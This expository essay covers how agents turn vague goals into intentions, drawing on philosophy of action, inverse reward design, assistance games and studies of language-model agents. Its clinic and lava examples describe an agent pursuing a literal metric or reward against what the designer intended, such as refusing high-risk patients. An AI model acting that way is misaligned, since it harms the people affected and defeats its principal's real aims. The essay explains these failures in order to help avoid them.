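# How Agents Turn Abstract Goals into Concrete Intentions, and What This Means for Artificial General Intelligence

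## What separates a goal from an intention

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent aims at, whether or not it has decided how to achieve it. An intention is a commitment to a course of action, and it guides the agent's further planning and behaviour. For example, a person whose goal is to be healthier might form the intention to swim on Tuesday evenings. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how agents get from goals to intentions. This matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because people give such systems goals in ordinary words and leave them to work out the actions.

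### Desires, goals, intentions and plans

A desire is a favourable attitude towards something, and by itself it doesn't commit anyone to anything. People want world peace, or sunshine tomorrow. *Reasoning about want*, a psychological paper on what listeners infer from the verb "want", mentions a person who wants to travel the world but never goes abroad. A desire gives rise to a goal when the agent starts aiming at the desired thing and looking for ways to get it. But an agent can aim at something without intending it. A woman who buys a lottery ticket aims to win the jackpot, but she can only intend to buy the ticket, because she doesn't control the draw.

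The lottery case comes from *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001), which investigated how ordinary speakers tell the two attitudes apart. Malle and Knobe proposed that speakers consider an attitude's content, its role in reasoning, and the commitment it involves. The content of an intention is always something the agent will do, while a desire can be for anything. In a sample from a news database, what followed "intend", "plan" and "decide" referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Desires also tend to start reasoning, while intentions tend to end it. For example, someone who craves chocolate thinks about where to buy some and, as a result, decides to walk to the corner shop.

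Commitment means that the agent treats the question as closed. A diner who has settled on the hamburger does not weigh it against the pizza again when the waiter arrives. To test whether people respond to signs of commitment, Malle and Knobe gave students sentences about a woman and a move to Europe, with the verb left blank. When the sentence added that she had already given notice, 84 per cent chose a verb of intention. The figure fell to 41 per cent when the sentence said only that the move was for next year, and to 15 per cent when it described a childhood dream of moving "some day". These questionnaire answers are evidence about the everyday concept of intention and don't show what goes on inside an agent, but they show which outward signs people rely on, such as money already spent or alternatives turned down.

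Intentions also have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires do not. A person who knows there isn't time to both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman (1984) gives this example in *Two Faces of Intention*, and the demand for consistency is one of his grounds for treating intentions as more than combinations of belief and desire.

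A plan is a structure of intended steps, usually incomplete at first and filled in later. Bratman points out that the word can also mean an abstract structure that nobody need have adopted. A training schedule is a plan only in this abstract sense until a runner intends to follow it. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on partial plans, and the *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* attributes their incompleteness to agents' limited resources. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) says that even an incomplete plan settles a question about the future, which raises the problem of how to get there, and then rules out some answers to that problem. For example, someone who has decided to spend the first week of May in Lisbon must still find a flight, and can turn down a dinner in London that Wednesday without further thought.

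### Two ways for a goal to be abstract

An abstract goal is vague, remote from any available action, or both. "Be a good parent" is vague. Two parents who agree on every fact about a child's week may still disagree about whether they did well, and somebody has to decide what counts as good parenting before the question can be settled. "Win this chess game" is exact, since the rules define checkmate, but it is abstract because it is remote. No first move wins the game, so the player has to find a route through dozens of moves, half of which the opponent chooses.

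An agent with a vague goal has to specify it by replacing it with a more definite version of the same goal. If the goal is definite but remote, the agent needs means-end reasoning to work out which actions would bring it about. An agent may be good at one but not the other. A chess program, for example, can search many moves ahead for a winning line and still have no way of deciding what would make someone a good parent.

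A goal can also be vague and close at hand. "Say something kind to her now" requires a judgement about what would be kind, but no long chain of steps. Many goals that matter in practice, such as better health or a well-run clinic, are both vague and remote, and people can easily move from one problem to the other without noticing. A manager who asks which software would make the clinic run well is already looking for the means before deciding what counts as running well.

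### Intending to act, acting intentionally, acting with an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes the three main uses of the word "intention" as the starting point for the philosophical subject. For example, a book reviewer intends to send her review on Friday, which is an intention for the future. She is also typing intentionally, and she is typing with the intention of finishing the first paragraph, which is her further purpose in pressing the keys.

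A person can do what he intended without doing it intentionally, as when he intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because he forgot about it. He can also do something intentionally without intending it. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisonous and goes on pumping. He intends to pump the water and neither intends nor wants the harm, but he still poisons the household intentionally.

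Bratman gives a more contentious case. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, and trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target by skill. Bratman argues that he hit it intentionally but did not intend to hit it. If he had intended to, then by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the second target, and he would have held two intentions he knew he could not both fulfil. That would be irrational, but his strategy is plainly sensible. So he intended to try for each target.

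According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this account multiplies intention-like states. An alternative view is that the player does intend to hit both targets, and that the demand for consistency sometimes gives way to other considerations, but the dispute is unresolved. The pumping case supports a similar caution without relying on consistency, because it shows that an observer cannot infer an agent's commitments just from what it does knowingly and on purpose.

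Philosophers also disagree about which use of the word "intention" is basic. Bratman starts with intentions for the future, whereas Anscombe started with action. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads her monograph as primarily an account of doing something on purpose. Some of her successors, including Michael Thompson, hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since people say "I'm visiting the zoo next Thursday" days before they go.

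Mistakes are a problem for Thompson's view that to intend something is to be on the way to doing it. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but turns left where he should have turned right. If he no longer counts as walking home by the shortest route, then he intends something he is not on the way to doing. If he still counts, it is hard to explain, without appealing to his intention, how his steps are directed at a route he can no longer complete. The case favours the majority position, which treats an intention as a state of the agent that can exist before any step and survive a mistaken one. Defenders of Thompson's view can reply that the conditions for being on the way to doing something are looser than the objection assumes.

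### The chain of "why" and "how"

The questions "Why?" and "How?" connect a general aim to a present act. Anscombe used "Why?" to pick out intentional actions. A cook might say that she is chopping nuts because she is making a salad, and that she is making a salad because friends are coming to dinner. Each answer is more general than the last, until she reaches something she does for its own sake. Asking "How?" reverses the order, from feeding friends to making a salad to chopping nuts, and ends at something she can simply do.

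The chain has two kinds of link. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, buying watercress is a means to making the salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. In both cases, the larger action provides the reason for the smaller one and determines when it should stop. A cook who keeps chopping nuts after tossing and dressing the salad no longer has a good answer to the question "Why?".

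It is easier to explain an action by its goal than to derive the action from the goal. Having friends to dinner explains why a cook is chopping, but doesn't require it, because the cook could make many other dishes. Someone who sees only the chopping also can't tell whether the cook is making a salad or a cake. General goals and particular actions therefore constrain each other only loosely, which causes most of the difficulty in turning goals into intentions.

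The same behaviour can also be described in several ways. The cook is chopping nuts, making a salad and perhaps waking the baby. Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The cook can intentionally make a salad without intentionally waking the baby. Psychologists can study the levels separately. In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson had people memorise sequences of letters and report them by moving a cursor to lettered targets. They could make the aiming harder by shrinking the targets, and vary the difficulty of the memory task independently.

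### The steps, and why agents repeat them

Thompson holds that "I want to", "I intend to" and "I am doing" mark how far an action has progressed. Malle and Knobe found a similar order in everyday thinking. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on Saturday asks whether she can and whether she would rather do something else, and only then decides. A fuller account needs six steps, which can be illustrated by the example of a man who wants better health.

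He begins by making the goal definite, deciding that better health will mean climbing the four flights to his flat without a rest. Next he chooses a course, such as swimming rather than cycling, and commits himself to it. Commitment is the disposition to keep an intention and act on it unless something counts as a reason to reconsider, which means reopening the question the intention had settled. He then divides the project into subgoals, such as joining a pool and then swimming a steady 500 metres. Subgoals are intermediate states he aims at because reaching them helps him reach a further goal. He ties the intention to an occasion by resolving to drive to the pool when he leaves work on Tuesday. On Tuesday he has to execute it, and people often fail to do what they fully intended. Finally, he must keep or revise the intention as things change. A shoulder injury would be a reason to reconsider,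 and so would reaching the fourth floor without a rest.

Real agents repeat, reorder and skip steps in this sequence. If the pool costs too much, the swimmer goes back to choosing a course of action, and after a worrying blood test he might reconsider what he meant by health. Agents can also commit before they have much of a plan. Malle and Knobe suggest that people will say a presidential candidate intends to reform the prisons even when they know the candidate has not worked out how. Someone who waves to a friend across the street skips most of the steps. The steps are ordered by dependence rather than by time, since each relies on some answer to the ones before it, and that answer can be provisional.

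### Artificial agents and the clinic

Computer science has its own terms for parts of this process. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a reward function scores what happens. A policy specifies the program's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation it may meet. A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and reading the results.

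A stated goal is the goal as somebody gives it to the agent, for example in a reward function or a written instruction. The agent's operational intention is what it is actually set to do, and the test is what it would do differently if circumstances changed. The two can differ, in people as well as in programs.

In an invented example, a clinic's director tells the manager, or a language-model agent doing the manager's job, to "deal with missed appointments". The clinic takes 1,000 bookings a month, and patients miss 180 of them. Patients whom the clinic classes as high-risk, meaning especially likely to miss a visit, make 200 of the bookings and miss 90, or 45 per cent. The other patients make 800 bookings and also miss 90, or just over 11 per cent.

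## Making a vague goal definite enough to act on

The clinic's director has not said what would count as dealing with missed appointments, so the manager has to decide. Suppose he takes it to mean lowering the share of bookings that patients miss, which is now 18 per cent. He could stop taking bookings from patients who are likely to miss them, or he could send reminders to everyone, which would cut missed appointments by a third.

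| Policy | Bookings | Missed | Missed rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 820 |
| Refuse high-risk patients | 800 | 90 | 11.25% | 710 |
| Send reminders | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 880 |

Refusal lowers the missed rate more than reminders do, and reminders would have to cut misses by more than 37.5 per cent to beat it. But refusal leaves the clinic with 110 fewer kept appointments a month than before, while reminders add 60, so few directors would want the manager to choose refusal. His means-end reasoning was correct, but he had already replaced a vague goal with a definite one that left out most of what the director cared about.

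### Why means-end reasoning has to wait

The philosophers Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argued that this earlier step is itself a form of practical reasoning. Their shared argument can be summarized in six steps.

1. Means-end reasoning looks for actions that would bring about an end, so the end must be definite enough for the agent to tell whether an action would do so.
2. Many of the ends people care about most are not that definite.
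3. With such an end, the agent must first replace it with a more definite version.
4. Making this replacement is not choosing a means, because the definite version does not cause the original end to come about. It says what the end consists in.
5. Nor is it deduction, because a vague end fits several definite versions and entails none of them.
6. People make the replacement by thinking, and they can do it well or badly. So some practical reasoning is neither means-end reasoning nor deduction.

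The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* illustrates the second step with people who want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends but aren't clear what either requires. It adds that this vagueness keeps them from judging their options as well as from finding means. Someone who doesn't know what success would be can't rank possible careers or say which would be good enough.

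The Aramis transit project illustrates the first and third steps. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on this system of small guided vehicles, which was meant to take each passenger to his destination without stops or changes. Millgram (2008) remarks in *Specificationism* that a commuter might hear this description and want the system built, but that nobody could have asked a supplier to bid on a part until somebody had finished deciding what to build.

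The fourth step relies on the difference between a means and a part. Buying watercress is a means to making a salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) applies this distinction to ends in interpreting Aristotle. A constituent of an end, unlike a means, already counts as achieving some or all of it. For a man who wants a happy retirement, an afternoon with his grandchildren may be part of that retirement rather than something that produces it, and in working out the other parts he is working out what he wanted.

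As for the fifth step, Richardson (1994) notes in *Specifying ends* that the ends and norms people start from need not be strictly universal. People could deduce what to do from "keep your promises" if it covered every possible act, but hardly anyone who accepts it thinks that it does. *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (Richardson, 1990) instead requires that anything that satisfies the more definite norm also satisfy the original, and that the more definite norm add relevant detail, such as who is to act, when, where and by what means. "Visit my mother on Sundays" can therefore specify "be a good son", but "visit my mother or rob a bank" can't, because someone could satisfy it by robbing a bank, which isn't a way of being a good son.

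The argument proves slightly less than intended, because an agent can often do something useful before its goal is definite. A student who has no idea what a successful career would be for her can still learn to write clearly, because that would help in most of the careers she might settle on. But an agent can't use a vague goal to choose between courses of action that lead to different versions of it, or to decide when to stop.

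### Good specifications and convenient ones

The sixth step is the most disputed. David Hume held that reason serves the passions, and many of his successors conclude that reason can find means but cannot assess final ends. They can accept that people replace vague ends with definite ones while denying that any reasoning guides the replacement. On this view, a manager who chose the missed rate because it was easy to calculate made no mistake in reasoning, however bad the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that reflection on ends has no straightforward criteria of success, and that people often can't tell when they have finished. Richardson's conditions for a specification don't show that the manager made a mistake, because lowering the missed rate is arguably one way of dealing with missed appointments, and it supplies relevant detail.

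The objection is awkward for Richardson because he had made a similar one himself. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and must use judgement to weigh them when they conflict. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) quotes Richardson's complaint that weighing duties by intuition is arbitrary and has no rational grounding. Specification has the same fault if an agent may specify an end in whatever way suits it.

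In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson argued that an agent should specify an end so that it fits best with all of its other ends, using a trained ability to notice which of those ends a situation affects. In *Practical coherence*, a chapter of his later book, Richardson (1994) explains how fit can justify a step from a general norm to a particular conclusion that deduction doesn't support. Other norms that the agent accepts can support the step, and laying out that support builds coherence among them.

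The clinic's director presumably also wants to treat people who are ill, be fair to them and keep the doctors busy. Refusing patients to lower the missed rate conflicts with all of these aims, so the manager has a reason beyond taste to reject that specification. Increasing the number of kept appointments fits better, but this measure can also favour turning away people who may need care most. If the clinic refused the high-risk patients and filled their 200 places with others who missed 11.25 per cent of their visits, it would have about 888 kept appointments, more than the 880 it would get from reminders. To fit the director's other aims, the goal has to include who is seen as well as how many.

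Revision can run in either direction. The manager above used a general aim, fairness, to correct a particular measure, but he could have started from a firm conviction that nobody should turn away a diabetic patient for missing two visits and used it to work out what fairness required. Richardson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning*, finds the same idea in the political philosopher John Rawls, who described working "from both ends". Garver, reviewing Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, gives the example of someone who revises an end by thinking about what to do. She starts out wanting to be a doctor, but the more she learns about becoming and being one, the better law school looks.

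John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick thought a conflict between two considerations could be settled rationally only by appeal to a third that was more general and better supported than either, which led them towards a single highest principle. Richardson replies that a more general consideration doesn't always have more authority. People are often surer that a particular act was cruel than they are of any theory of cruelty. So an agent can adjust its ends to support one another without measuring them all on one scale, and the agent itself must decide when the question is settled.

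One weakness of coherence is that the most coherent set of ends may change a great deal when circumstances change only a little. The doctoral dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) recommends being flexible about a plan early on and more reluctant to change it later. This is sensible, but it means we can't judge a set of ends only by how well they fit together at one moment. A deeper problem is that bad ends can also fit together. If a manager cares only about his bonus and a quiet waiting room, refusing high-risk patients serves both aims.

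The same dispute arose in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook asks doctors to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. According to Furlan, its early editions relied on balancing these principles in each case, and later ones made them more specific to reduce conflicts. *Principlism's Balancing Act* objects that nobody can specify or balance the principles without an account of what is good for people, which the approach lacks. Other critics prefer to reason by comparing cases, but *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* replies that one such method, Carson Strong's, works in much the same way as specification. Both points seem right. Any ethics that applies to cases needs something like specification, which has to start from some ends worth having.

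Richardson's reply therefore answers the charge that specifications are arbitrary, but not the worry that the ends themselves may be bad. It gives the director a way to tell a good specification from one that merely suits her at the time. It is less useful to someone acting on her behalf, because the ends that have to fit together are hers, and the manager or the language-model agent has only her instruction.

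### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Writing down everything she wants may not solve the director's problem. Furlan argues that no finite list of exceptions can complete a moral principle, and designers of reward functions face a similar difficulty because they can't foresee every situation the agent will meet. To get around this, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

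In their running example, a robot must cross a map to reach a target. The designer has seen maps with grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that gives points for reaching the target and penalizes crossing grass more than crossing dirt. Later, the robot must cross a map that also contains lava. The designer never thought about lava, so the stated reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward literally will cross the lava whenever that is the shortest way.

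The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well on the maps she knew. Each reward function assigns a weight to every feature of the terrain. Call the intended weights *t*, the stated weights *s* and the set of training maps *M*. The robot's belief about the intended weights is then

P(*t* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*t*) × exp(β *t*·φ(*s*)) / Z(*t*).

P(*t*) is how likely the robot thought *t* was before it saw the stated reward. φ(*s*) lists how much of each feature the robot would meet on the training maps if it followed *s*, such as the number of grass squares it would cross. Multiplying this list by the intended weights gives *t*·φ(*s*), which is how good that behaviour would be by the intended standard. β measures how reliably the designer picks rewards that produce good behaviour. Z(*t*) adds up exp(β *t*·φ(*v*)) over every reward *v* she could have written, so the formula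 compares how well *s* did with the alternatives.

The designer never considered lava, and no training map contains any, so the robot would cross none of it whichever reward it followed. The weight that *t* gives to lava is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and Z(*t*), and affects neither. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about grass and dirt, they don't change. The robot remains uncertain whether lava is harmless, even though the stated reward gives lava a weight of zero.

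To act on that uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible intended rewards consistent with the evidence, then choose the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Some of the sampled rewards gave lava a very low score, so the robot went around it. In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, including when they had only noisy readings of each kind of terrain.

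The director's measure can be read in the same way. When she named the missed rate, she was probably thinking of reminders, phone calls and evening clinics, which don't change how many bookings the clinic takes. If bookings stay at 1,000, each missed appointment avoided is one more kept, so she would have had as much reason to name the missed rate if she wanted more patients seen as if she cared about the rate itself. Her choice of measure is therefore no evidence of which she wanted. Sending reminders improves on the present situation either way. Refusing bookings improves the rate slightly more, but makes things much worse if she wanted more patients seen, so a cautious agent would send reminders.

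Choosing by the worst case can make an agent too cautious. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid gravel if it has never seen that, and a clinic run on this principle might never try anything new. The method also depends on the designer's judgement about the situations she did consider. If she overlooked a puddle on one of the training maps, the robot will infer that she didn't mind it walking through puddles. Interpreting a reward correctly also doesn't ensure that a trained system will pursue it, since systems can learn the wrong goal in training.

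### Learning the goal while helping

In inverse reward design, an agent infers what the designer wants from a finished reward function. But people also reveal what they want in other ways, such as through their later actions, and an agent working alongside them can keep learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation in 2016 in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

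An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a quantity, usually written θ, that represents the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across her possible goals, weighted by their probabilities.

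This arrangement produces helpful behaviour without separate rules. Suppose a person has laid a short row of stones that could be the start of a house or a garden wall. An assistant that is unsure which she wants can extend the row, because both need it, and then wait to see whether she turns a corner. It has a reason to watch her because her choices give it information about its own reward. It also has a reason to accept correction as long as it thinks she knows something about θ that it doesn't.

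For years, researchers could solve only very small games of this type, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the human might have and predict how she would act under each. In the 2025 paper *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reported a method for larger games. They created an assistance game in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, in which the player's goal was one of more than 10^400 possible structures. The assistant could see the player's actions but not the structure she was trying to build.

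AssistanceZero, a method from Laidlaw and colleagues, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The rules of Go determine who has won, but an assistant doesn't know what the player would count as success. Its neural network therefore also predicts the rewards and the human's next actions, and the search uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty. The resulting assistant did better than others the researchers trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

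This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from behaviour when the possible goals are known in advance and easy to describe in blocks, but weaker evidence about goals like the director's. An assistance game treats the human's goal as definite but hidden from the assistant, whereas Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson thought that people often haven't yet made their goals definite. If the director has never considered whether fewer misses would be worth turning patients away, there is no value of θ for an assistant to discover, and asking her would prompt her to decide.

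### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that is unsure what someone wants can ask, but questions take people's time and delay the work. To decide whether to ask, the agent can use a standard method from decision theory. It calculates how well it would do on average if it learned the answer before choosing, and subtracts how well it would do on average by choosing now. The difference is the value of the answer, and the agent should ask if that value outweighs the time and delay.

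In simple cases, the expected loss from guessing is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. If there is a one in ten chance that the director wanted the monthly report arranged by doctor rather than by week, and redoing it would take five hours, guessing wastes half an hour on average, so a question that takes her two minutes to answer is worth asking. Asking may not be worthwhile if she is away until Monday and needs the report on Friday.

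An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does, so an agent can be very unsure of a goal and still have no reason to ask about it. Suppose an agent has chosen to send reminders without knowing whether the director cares about the missed rate or about patients seen. If only the rate matters, it will be three-quarters of a percentage point higher than if the agent had refused patients, which is hardly worth an interruption. But an agent that is about to refuse high-risk patients should ask. Even if it is 80 per cent confident that only the rate matters, there is a 20 per cent chance that the director cares about patients seen. In that case, refusing patients would lose 170 kept appointments a month compared with reminders, which makes the expected loss 34. It would also harm the patients who go without care.

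An agent needs to ask fewer questions when its actions are reversible. If it drafts a reminder and shows it to the director before sending it, she can correct the wording then, so the agent doesn't have to ask about it beforehand. Asking too many questions also makes the answers less reliable, because someone who receives 20 of them in a morning will start approving things without reading them. An agent can often avoid this by stating its assumptions and carrying on, provided somebody could still undo the work if an assumption was wrong.

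### How language-model agents handle underspecified requests

Language-model agents face this choice constantly, because most requests leave something out. In the 2025 paper *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how agents handle it. They used a language model to rewrite reports of real software bugs without important details, then had agents try to fix the bugs under three conditions. Agents received the full report, only the shortened report, or the shortened report and the chance to question a simulated user, which was another language model that had the full report.

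Agents that asked questions regained much of the performance they had lost to missing details. But they seldom asked unless their instructions encouraged it, and even then most of the models had trouble telling a complete report from an incomplete one. So the agents could use an answer once they had it, but had trouble noticing that they needed one. Because a simulated user replies at once and never gets annoyed, the experiment shows how useful the information was but gives little evidence about whether a busy programmer would have wanted the questions.

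Knowing what to ask is also difficult. For *QuestBench*, also published in 2025, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang wrote problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and had models choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only about 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. Real requests are harder in one respect, because one answer may not supply everything that's missing.

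Guessing can also work, up to a point. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) found that models met unstated requirements about 41 per cent of the time, but that prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A company may therefore believe that its instructions are adequate because its present model happens to guess well, and discover that they aren't only when it changes models. All three studies used models that have since been superseded, and current agents may well fail less often, but the distinction between noticing a gap, choosing a question and making a good guess still applies to them.

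Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells them to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them. A model that receives "deal with missed appointments" should therefore assume that the director still wants her patients treated, though she didn't say so. It should not decide that she really needs a different scheduling system and install one. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude find ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible.

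OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, likewise directs them to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording, including what would happen if they misread it. When a request is ambiguous, a model may make a sensible guess, state its assumptions and ask a question where appropriate. If it is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean towards caution and try to limit any harm that can't be undone.

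Both companies' recommendations roughly match the result of the calculation about questions, but without the numbers. The model still has to make the hardest judgement, which is how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter to someone about whom it may have only a few lines of text. The guidance describes what the companies want, so experiments like those of Vijayvargiya and colleagues are needed to find out how far the models follow it. A director who knows that she would never accept refusals can make the judgement easier by ruling them out, although limits on permitted means raise their own design questions.

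### When the terms of a goal stop fitting the world

A goal that was once definite can become vague. Suppose the clinic abolishes bookings and lets patients walk in. The missed rate is the number of missed bookings divided by the number of bookings, so it is now zero divided by zero. An agent with the goal of lowering this rate can't tell whether it is doing well, though the director's reasons for caring about missed appointments may be as strong as ever.

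Peter de Blanc described a more general form of this problem in 2011 in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of things and states an agent uses to represent its surroundings. If an agent adopts a better ontology that lacks the items its goal refers to, the goal no longer has a clear meaning and the agent can't plan for it. For example, a machine whose goal mentions solid objects might come to represent everything as particles and fields. In de Blanc's cases the agent learns that its picture of the world was not quite accurate, whereas in the clinic the world itself changed.

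De Blanc suggested that, for simple models with a finite number of states, the agent should look for the mapping between old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, meaning that corresponding actions lead to corresponding states. The agent then gives each new state the value of the old states it corresponds to. If an agent thought a corridor had four positions and discovers that it has eight, it can pair up the new positions and still prefer the same end.

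This works best when the new picture refines the old one, as it does in the corridor. It is less reliable when the old picture grouped together things that the agent's designers would have wanted to distinguish. Two states can behave alike and still differ in ways that matter. In the walk-in clinic, a patient who stays at home because she has recovered looks the same as one who can't afford the bus. The old booking system counted both as misses if they had appointments, and no mapping from the old records to the new ones will separate them. Someone has to go back to the reason for wanting fewer missed appointments and specify the goal again.

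## Choosing one course and committing to it

The clinic's manager now knows roughly what the director wants, which is to see more patients without shutting out those who most need care. Suppose that phoning only the high-risk patients and texting reminders to everyone would each prevent 60 missed appointments a month, but the clinic can afford only one. The manager could compare them for weeks. If he decides on text reminders, he will look for a supplier, stop asking about phone calls and tell the receptionists that they can use their mornings for other work, even though he has learned nothing new about either scheme and may like text reminders no more than he did before.

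### What an intention does in the planning theory

Bratman's planning theory is the most influential account of this change. According to Bratman (1987), an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and serves as a starting point for reasoning about means. Even a very strong desire may do none of this. In one of his examples, a man's strongest desire is to go to the library at noon, but he is still wondering whether to go to a concert instead. Once he intends to go to the library, he stops thinking about the concert and starts looking at bus times.

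In the planning theory, this intention has the same three roles as the decision to spend a week in Lisbon. It settles a question, requires the man to work out how to carry it out, and rules out other options. He can also plan on the assumption that he will be at the library, for example by arranging to meet a friend there.

An agent with unlimited time and knowledge might not need intentions, since it could work out the best action at every moment, but real agents benefit from deciding early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three advantages that Bratman sees in deciding early. An agent can decide in advance what to do when it won't be able to think, or will think badly. It can carry out long projects that depend on what it does later. And other people can coordinate with it, as the receptionists do when they fill their mornings with other work.

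Intentions have to fit together to provide these advantages. Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if a single plan could contain them all without contradicting itself, and strongly consistent if the agent could carry out that plan in a world where its beliefs are true. If a man intends to swim and to eat with his sister on Tuesday evening, his intentions are weakly consistent because an evening can include both, but they are not strongly consistent if he believes that the pool is open only while she is serving dinner. The theory also requires means-end coherence. If he believes that he must join the pool before he can swim, he has to intend to join it, though he can wait until shortly before Tuesday to form that intention.

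### Whether intention is only belief and desire

Many philosophers have hoped to explain all this without adding intention to the list of basic mental states. On their view, a man who intends to go to the library only wants to go, believes that catching the bus will get him there, and wants to go enough to act. Donald Davidson later proposed a slightly different view, that an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

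Ties are a problem for Davidson's account because it bases intention on how good the options seem. The manager doesn't judge reminders to be better than phone calls, so if intending a scheme means judging it better than the alternatives, he can't intend either one. Suppose we require only that he judge the scheme to be no worse than any other. He could then intend reminders, but he would make the same judgement about phone calls, so he would intend both schemes while knowing that the clinic can pay for only one.

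Eugene Chislenko defends Davidson on this point by arguing that an agent faced with a tie can drift, without intending anything, until one option stands out. For example, a donkey between two identical bales of hay may find itself a step closer to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that drifting doesn't help when options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as equal. Phone calls do more for the patients most likely to miss their appointments, while text reminders reach everyone. If the manager finds the two on a par, a slightly lower price for text messages won't settle the matter, so he will have to choose one himself.

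Weakness of will raises another difficulty. A smoker can conclude that she ought to quit and still decide to keep smoking, so a person's judgement about what is best can differ from what she intends. Davidson answered that the smoker judges quitting to be better only in light of the considerations she has in mind, not without qualification. Few philosophers have accepted this, since she seems able to judge without qualification that quitting is better and still light a cigarette.

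These objections apply to theories that identify intention with a judgement. A theory based on desire can avoid them, because desires needn't follow judgements. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for an intention. The agent wants some outcome. She believes that a situation will arise in which a certain action would make the outcome more likely. And if she came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and belief would make her start the action without further reasoning. The man who is still wondering about the concert doesn't meet the third condition, because he would have more thinking to do at noon.

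Sinhababu then explains the features that Bratman considered distinctive. Desires direct attention to whatever might satisfy them, so someone who wants to go to the library will naturally think about buses. The tendency not to reconsider needs no special explanation, because people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. One intention rules out another, Sinhababu argues, because people don't make plans for situations they believe won't arise. He imagines someone who has no wish to go to the library but believes at eight in the morning that he will form an intention to go there at noon. This belief alone keeps him from planning anything else for noon, though he doesn't yet intend to go.

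Michael Ridge, who also wants to reduce intention to desire and belief, proposed adding a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that this would make people watch themselves for signs of deliberation, just as someone who badly wants not to blush keeps checking whether she is blushing. Most people who have made a decision stop thinking about it.

The reductive account explains well why some intentions are less stable than others. Sinhababu describes a woman who intends to leave her boyfriend and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. On Sinhababu's account, seeing and hearing him plead strengthens her desire for him more than knowing that he would, and her intention was only as stable as the desires behind it.

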